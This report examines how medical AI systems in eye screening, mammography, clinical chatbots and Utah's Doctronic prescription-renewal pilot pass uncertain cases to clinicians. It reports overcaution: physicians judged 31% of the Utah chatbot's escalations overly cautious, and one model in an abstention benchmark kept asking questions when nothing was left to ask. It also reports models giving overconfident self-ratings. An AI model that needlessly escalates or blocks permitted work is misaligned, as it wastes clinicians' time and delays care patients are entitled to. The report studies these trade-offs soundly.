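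Human graders can also decline to grade an eye, but under NHS Scotland's *Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Grading Scheme 2021 v4.0* (2021), they should not report it as "not adequately visualised" if they can see enough disease to justify a referral. If a cataract hides half of a photograph and the other half shows dangerous new blood vessels, the grader refers the patient for the disease, because nothing in the hidden half could make the referral unnecessary. If the visible half looks healthy, the grader cannot clear the eye. Software could apply the same rule, giving positive results from poor photographs but never negative ones.

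Before the national introduction, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues audited the software on 78,601 images from 33,535 consecutive patients (*Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, 2013). People at two regional centres had already graded these images, and clinical experts arbitrated. This kind of audit can show whether the software agrees with experts on real, unselected photographs, but not what happens to patients once people stop looking at the photographs it clears. The programme's routine grades will not reveal disease that the software then misses, so people have to regrade a sample of the cleared photographs.

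In *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, Mellor, Mcgurnaghan and colleagues (2024) describe iGradingM as safe, cost-effective and robust, and present a possible successor. They used photographs and routine grades from 179,944 patients, but quality-assurance grades were available for only 744 images. The new program keeps the same division of work. It checks both eyes for any retinopathy or ungradable image, and either finding is a reason for manual grading.

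England has been more cautious. *Diabetic eye screening guidance when adequate images cannot be taken* requires qualified staff to do all grading. A more senior grader can overrule the image-quality decision made when the photographs were taken, and the last person to grade the images has the final say. *Automated grading to replace level 1 graders in the Diabetic Eye Screening* (Zhelev, Peters and colleagues, 2021), a review for the committee that advises the UK's governments on screening, examined the case for replacing the first human grader with software.

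### How many eyes nobody could grade

The workload left for people depends heavily on the share of ungradable photographs, which varies widely:

| Setting | Eye drops | Ungradable |
|---|---|---|
| South London screening service, study published in 2011 | For everyone | 4.2% of 8,271 screening visits |
| Grampian region of Scotland, 2003 | When needed | 11.9% of 5,575 patients |
| IDx-DR's US trial | When needed | 3.9% of 852 participants |
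| German diabetes centre using IDx-DR | None | 25.5% of 1,716 patients |
| Google's programme in India | When needed | 20.9% of 4,537 images |

The London figure comes from *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (Goatman, Charnley and colleagues, 2011). The rows are not strictly comparable, since some count patients and others count images or visits, and the cameras and quality standards differ. Drops probably explain only part of the variation, because the Indian programme used them when needed and still had a rate five times that of the US trial.

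Programmes also differ in what they do with these patients. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography and Its Comparison with an Automated Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Software*, a small study at a Singapore hospital, classed patients with poor photographs as non-urgent referrals, along with those who had moderate disease. That is safe if the patient attends, but it groups people known to have retinopathy with people whose status is unknown.

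None of these rates shows how many referred patients then saw a specialist. The MASAI breast screening trial provides limited evidence. Nine women declined to return for a technical recall, compared with 96 technical recalls counted in the trial, or roughly 9%. These women lived in an area with an organised programme and only needed another mammogram. Attendance could easily be worse among patients who have to travel to an eye hospital. Scotland is well placed to measure attendance because its central system tracks each patient through the screening pathway.

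### Separating the handoff from the rest of the AI

A simulation can compare 16 pairs of thresholds on the same mammograms without risk to anyone, but its results depend on assumptions about how people will react. A roll-out such as PRAIM can reveal unexpected reactions, such as radiologists changing viewers halfway through a worklist. But radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI, which makes its effect harder to measure. MASAI avoided that problem through random assignment, so it is the strongest evidence that sharing cases can work, although it tested only one rule, with 16 radiologists at one reading centre.

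MASAI also tested several changes at once. The AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists readier to dismiss doubtful findings in low-risk examinations and more alert in high-risk ones. This deliberately uses the tendency behind automation bias. The trial cannot show how much the scores contributed, or whether one reader without them would have done as well on low-risk cases.

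The trial provides even less evidence about the input check. At the AI group's detection rate, the 368 examinations without a score would contain two or three cancers, so the overall result would have barely changed even if the fallback had missed them all.

PRAIM comes closer to isolating the effect of one part of the handoff, the safety-net alert. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting an alert, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The adjusted gain in detection was 1.0 per 1,000, so the alert could account for most of the gain. The second radiologist might have flagged some of these cancers without the alert, although Eisemann and colleagues say they would have been missed.

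PRAIM's published counts also allow a rough check on two dangers from the earlier experiments. One is that a "normal" tag makes radiologists overlook cancer. Radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The lower rate in the AI group could mean that the tag reduced their vigilance. But chance could plausibly explain so small a difference, and radiologists in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of these women.

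The other danger is that clinicians take the absence of an AI result as reassurance, as may have happened in the respiratory failure experiment. In PRAIM, among examinations without a "normal" tag, radiologists in the AI group found 13.7 cancers per 1,000, even without counting those found after an alert. The control group's rate was 12.5. This gives no sign that a missing tag led radiologists to miss more cancers, and it may even have worked as a mild warning. These are raw counts from groups with different radiologists, so they are only suggestive.

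A screening programme could test the handoff directly by giving every examination the same AI analysis and randomly varying the message that radiologists receive when the AI is unsure. The programme's archive could assign the messages, as MASAI's archive randomly assigned more than 100,000 examinations without extra work for the radiographers.

### Why emergency and primary care may be different

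Breast screening has unusually uniform inputs. In MASAI, trained radiographers took two standard views of each breast on a single model of machine, and the software failed on 0.7% of examinations. The stroke program e-CTA failed on 18% of scans. At those rates, 7 of every 1,000 patients would need the fallback in screening, compared with about 180 in stroke care. A screening programme can handle 7 extra double readings, but an emergency department at night may have one doctor available for all 180.

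Eye screening also uses images taken in a range of conditions. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes photographs that field workers in India took with handheld cameras, without eye drops, in community settings at 20 sites. Software that works on photographs trained screeners take with tabletop cameras might reject many of these or give less reliable results.

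The patients also differ, because cancer is much more common in a clinic for women with breast lumps than in a screening programme. Suppose an AI program wrongly tags 3% of cancers as normal and correctly tags 63% of healthy women as normal, which is close to the main setting in Leibig's simulation. In a screening programme where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, about 1 in 3,500 women with a normal tag would have it. In the clinic, where perhaps 100 in 1,000 have cancer, the figure would be about 1 in 190. The normal tag would therefore be far less safe to rely on in the clinic, even if the AI program were just as accurate there. Its accuracy might also change, since it was trained on women without symptoms.

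Screening also allows more time to correct a mistake. A radiologist can put a difficult mammogram aside for a consensus meeting, and a woman whose cancer is missed will usually have another mammogram within two years. A patient with a blocked artery in the brain cannot wait for a consensus meeting or a later scan.

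## What changes when the system reads free text and talks with patients?

A patient with a cough can now describe it to a chatbot before anyone orders an X-ray. His message has no required fields and doesn't come from any particular device. He may leave out the blood he coughed up last week because it frightens him, or get the name of his heart drug wrong. His daughter may be typing for him.

Most of the input checks described so far are of little use for free text and conversation. Software can recognise a blank DICOM tag, but a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned looks the same as one he doesn't have. The system has to judge *evidence sufficiency*, or whether the facts collected so far are enough to support a particular answer. Crushing chest pain is enough evidence to send someone to an emergency department, but far from enough to choose a drug.

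A conversational system can also ask for what is missing, and Chow's rule extends to questions. With the earlier costs (20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm, 0.5 for a review), review was the best choice for a patient with a 10% chance of disease. Suppose that asking about coughed-up blood costs 0.05 in time and patience. One patient in five says yes, which raises the chance of disease to 42%, and the rest say no, which lowers it to 2%:

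- after "yes", review is still the cheapest choice, at 0.5
- after "no", clearing the patient costs 20 × 2% = 0.4
- expected cost of asking first = 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.47

Asking patients whether they have coughed up blood is slightly better than sending everyone for review, but a question is only worth asking if the system can mostly trust the answer. If half the patients who have coughed up blood deny it, the system clears them along with those who truthfully say no, and the expected loss rises to 1.26.

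### Decide, ask or defer

Tests of abstention usually give a model two choices, to answer or to abstain. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, split the second choice in two, because a case that needs one more fact is different from a case that needs a doctor. Their test works as follows:

1. The model reads part of a patient's record and a list of possible diagnoses. It can *decide* (name a diagnosis), *defer* (pass the case to a clinician) or *ask* (request one more fact).
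2. If it asks, it sees the questions whose answers are still hidden and picks one.
3. The researchers add the answer from the record. The model must then decide or defer.

The patients come from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic cases with known diagnoses. Yang and Wu took 50 cases covering 49 diseases and made four versions of each, showing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. In the first step, the models had to judge from the clinical facts alone, without being told how much of the evidence was hidden.

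Three large language models read the same 200 versions and did not all choose the same action in 137 of them. Qwen 3.8 27B requested more information most often, in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence and in 50% when it had all the evidence and there was nothing left to ask. Gemini 3.7 Flash named a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence. GPT 5.6 Terra deferred more often than Gemini. Some of these differences may come from the settings, since GPT ran with its reasoning turned off and the other two did not have a fixed reasoning setting.

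Asking did not clearly help. Yang and Wu compared the questions that Qwen chose with questions picked at random. After its own questions, Qwen went on to name a diagnosis in 68% of cases, against 57% after random ones, but about a third of the diagnoses were wrong either way. They also ran Qwen with only two choices. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Qwen's result | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
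|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The third choice reduced correct diagnoses by 27 and wrong ones by two. Wrong diagnoses fell by seven with full evidence, perhaps partly because Qwen so often asked a question that nobody could answer. They rose by five with incomplete evidence, where one extra fact may have made the model more likely to give a diagnosis without making it more accurate.

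Yang and Wu could not score the deferrals as right or wrong, because DDXPlus records the diagnosis for each case but not whether a doctor should have taken over, and no doctor actually did. Deferring a case that the model would have diagnosed correctly might have been sensible caution or a waste of a clinician's time. Researchers would need doctors to label the best action for each version, or a trial that followed the deferred patients, to tell which. The prompt also stated that this was a benchmark and not patient care, which may have changed how cautious the models were.

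Yang and Wu describe two other 2026 benchmarks that suggest the problem is general. Machcha and colleagues found that models with high diagnostic accuracy do not necessarily abstain at the right times. Cocchieri and colleagues found that models often answer even when abstaining is an explicit option.

### Scoring whether the evidence is enough

A hospital could instead use a sufficiency score to decide which AI diagnoses a clinician needs to check. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested this with Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. In most of the tests, the model takes a history, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The same model then reads the collected evidence again with its diagnosis and reasoning hidden, so that a persuasive argument cannot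 influence it. It rates the evidence on five levels, from "not sufficient at all" (0) to "fully sufficient" (1). The score is an average of the levels, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each:

score = 0 × *p*₁ + 0.25 × *p*₂ + 0.5 × *p*₃ + 0.75 × *p*₄ + 1 × *p*₅

The researchers first correct these probabilities for the model's bias toward some levels when it has no evidence. The higher-scoring half of the cases go through without review, and clinicians check the rest.

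The study used 1,605 cases in four groups. The third column gives the share of correct diagnoses among the accepted half:

| Cases | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on the accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| 551 with one of seven common acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| 274 from many specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| 181 with liver cancer, full records | 92.3% | 98.9% |

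In the first group, only 3 of the 88 wrong diagnoses were in the accepted half. Running the whole consultation five times and accepting the cases with the most consistent answers worked equally well but took about five times as much computing.

The score fails when the model misreads sufficient evidence. One patient with an inflamed gallbladder had a score of 0.85, yet the model diagnosed simple gallstone pain. Four repeat consultations gave the right answer, so comparing several runs would have helped. Repetition did not help in a case of tuberculosis of the nervous system. In three of five runs, the model found a positive tuberculosis test in the spinal fluid but still named other diseases.

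Missing evidence also caused errors. When Qiu and colleagues removed the scans from the liver records, accuracy on the accepted half fell from 98.9% to 84.6%. Even with full records, the model was only as accurate across the whole group as a simple search for cancer terms in the radiologists' reports.

The researchers therefore add a test before the system goes into use, in which a hospital tries it on 120 to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses. The system may accept cases in use only if its accuracy on the half of the test cases it accepts is above 95%, with a margin for chance. If it fails, the hospital tries the five-run method, and if that fails too, clinicians review every case.

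Qiu and colleagues simulated this with 200 random divisions of each group into trial cases and later cases. They report a *false-certification rate*, the share of divisions in which the system passed and then fell below 95% on the later cases. It was 0% for the common acute conditions and 3.5% for abdominal pain. It was also 0% for the mixed specialties, but only because the system never passed, even with the threshold lowered to 90%.

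These rates look better than they are because they are calculated over all divisions, including those where the system did not pass. When the liver records had scans but no radiologist's conclusions, the rate was 1.5%, or 3 divisions in 200, but the system passed in only those three, so every pass was false. The test protected patients mainly by almost never passing the system. The consultations also used existing records, so they did not test what happens when a patient forgets or conceals something. One of the two lead researchers also works for Mindray, a medical device company.

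### Can a model's stated confidence decide which cases to defer?

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is and defer the cases below a threshold. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on brain MRI with eight *vision-language models*, which take both images and text as input. The models ranged from InternVL2.5-8B (late 2024) to Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.6-27B (2026). Each model classified single slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and from 100 healthy volunteers by whether they showed a tumour or gross abnormality. It also rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

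The researchers then tried every possible threshold on the glioma patients' 1,206 slices, using the correct answers to choose the best one in hindsight. No threshold brought any of the eight models to an error rate of 5% or less on the slices it answered. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%.

The confidence figures mostly reflected which answer the model had given. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 97% when it reported a tumour and about 90% when it reported none, whether or not it was right. MedGemma-4B, a version trained for medicine, averaged 95% confidence but missed more than half of the slices with lesions. Rescaling the figures would make them less overconfident, but it would leave the slices in the same order, so a threshold would still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

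A rule based on confidence can also go wrong when the mix of patients changes. Gemma-4-12B flags 61.6% of abnormal slices and 29.8% of normal ones. If 700 of 1,000 slices are abnormal, the same proportion as in the study, it raises about 431 true alarms and 89 false ones, so 17% of its alarms are wrong. If only 100 are abnormal, it raises about 62 true alarms and 268 false ones, so 81% are wrong. Its alarms are still the answers with the highest confidence, so a threshold would keep them and defer the more reliable "no tumour" answers.

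A hospital that tested the thresholds on healthy people could pick the worst model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly classified 84% of the slices from healthy volunteers, mainly because it rarely reported a tumour, but it found only 4% of the abnormal slices in patients.

These models are fairly small, and a radiologist would normally have many slices and several types of scan to compare. The correct answers came from outlines that experts had drawn using all the scan types, so a lesion may not have been visible on the slice a model saw. When Sabbaghziarani and colleagues kept only large lesions and normal slices well away from any lesion, the four models they retested still missed the 5% target.

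The weakness may lie in how these models express confidence. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical model to return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing its answer as text. In three of four kinds of task, its probabilities matched its accuracy much better than did those of a text-writing version built on the same model and images. The two versions' answers were about equally accurate. The new version also had an extra trained component and more detailed training targets, so the format may not explain the whole gain. Tang and Chen say the results are not evidence that the model is ready for clinical use.

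### AMIE and the supervising doctor

Given these results, researchers testing chatbots on clinical consultations have so far kept a doctor involved in every case. AMIE, an experimental system from Google, takes a patient's history by text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a version with guardrails could ask questions but could not give individual advice on diagnosis or treatment. It passed every case to a primary care doctor, so the handoff did not depend on the system detecting that a case was difficult. The doctor reviewed the case after the conversation and had to authorise any individual advice.

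The researchers tested this in a randomised study of simulated consultations. Two comparison groups, one of primary care doctors and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, took histories under the same restrictions as AMIE. AMIE performed better than both groups, and the supervising doctors strongly preferred its consultations. But clinicians are not usually forbidden to give advice while taking a history, so the study did not compare AMIE with their ordinary work.

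*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE in a busy primary care clinic at an academic medical centre, where real patients used it for urgent care visits. A safety physician supervised each conversation live over a video call, with the patient sharing their screen. Most patients completed the conversation and attended their scheduled appointments. Patients were positive about AMIE, and clinical evaluators rated its communication highly.

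Live supervision is a sensible way to begin, but it takes a doctor's time for the whole conversation. It also makes it hard to tell whether the system would alert a doctor on its own. Reviewing cases afterwards takes less of the doctor's time, but the doctor then has to contact the patient again to ask any question AMIE missed.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest towards removing the doctor. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as the company keeps to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated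 Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. An outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the old label or the pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with the verified identity.
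3. The system checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for a newer prescription.
4. The chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests.
5. If the answers fit its guidelines, the system approves 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug. It cannot start a drug or change a dose, and it excludes controlled substances.

The first three steps are ordinary provenance checks, and they make the system less dependent on the patient's memory. A case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah if there is a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information or possible complications from the drug, or if the case is too complex for the guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

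The software does not hand the patient to a clinician when it cannot read the label or match the name. It tells the patient that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support. A patient with a smudged label and two blood pressure tablets left would have to find a doctor on their own.

Physicians handle the escalated cases throughout the pilot. Their review of the system's own decisions shrinks in three phases:

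| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Press accounts differ from this plan. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would require many more reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase, so there would be far fewer reviews than planned. After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one.

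In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, though the state has begun an independent review.

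Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure, that either the first physician or a second one found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the other 3% held steady once physicians stopped checking renewals in advance, about 30 of every 1,000 recommended renewals would reach a pharmacy even though neither of two physicians would have approved them.

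The physicians also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the chatbot and the physician would work from the same incomplete history and might well agree. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the AI had gathered enough information.

Doctors' groups objected on similar grounds. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires reassessing doses, side effects and interactions, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in phase one. The American College of Physicians opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety.

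Doctronic argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient, so a chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may collect more information than some patients are now asked for. That comparison is fair for a stable patient on a familiar drug, but a patient's regular clinic may have laboratory results and notes that the patient would not think to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should depend on access to those records.

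The state and the company also disagree somewhat about the 31% of escalations that physicians found too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and is not in a hurry to reduce it. Loosening the rules would save physicians' time, but the system might also approve some of the renewals in the other 69% of escalations. To choose a threshold, the state would need to know what happened to patients after their renewals. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm it learns of, but a patient with a new side effect may go to another doctor, who has no reason to tell the company.
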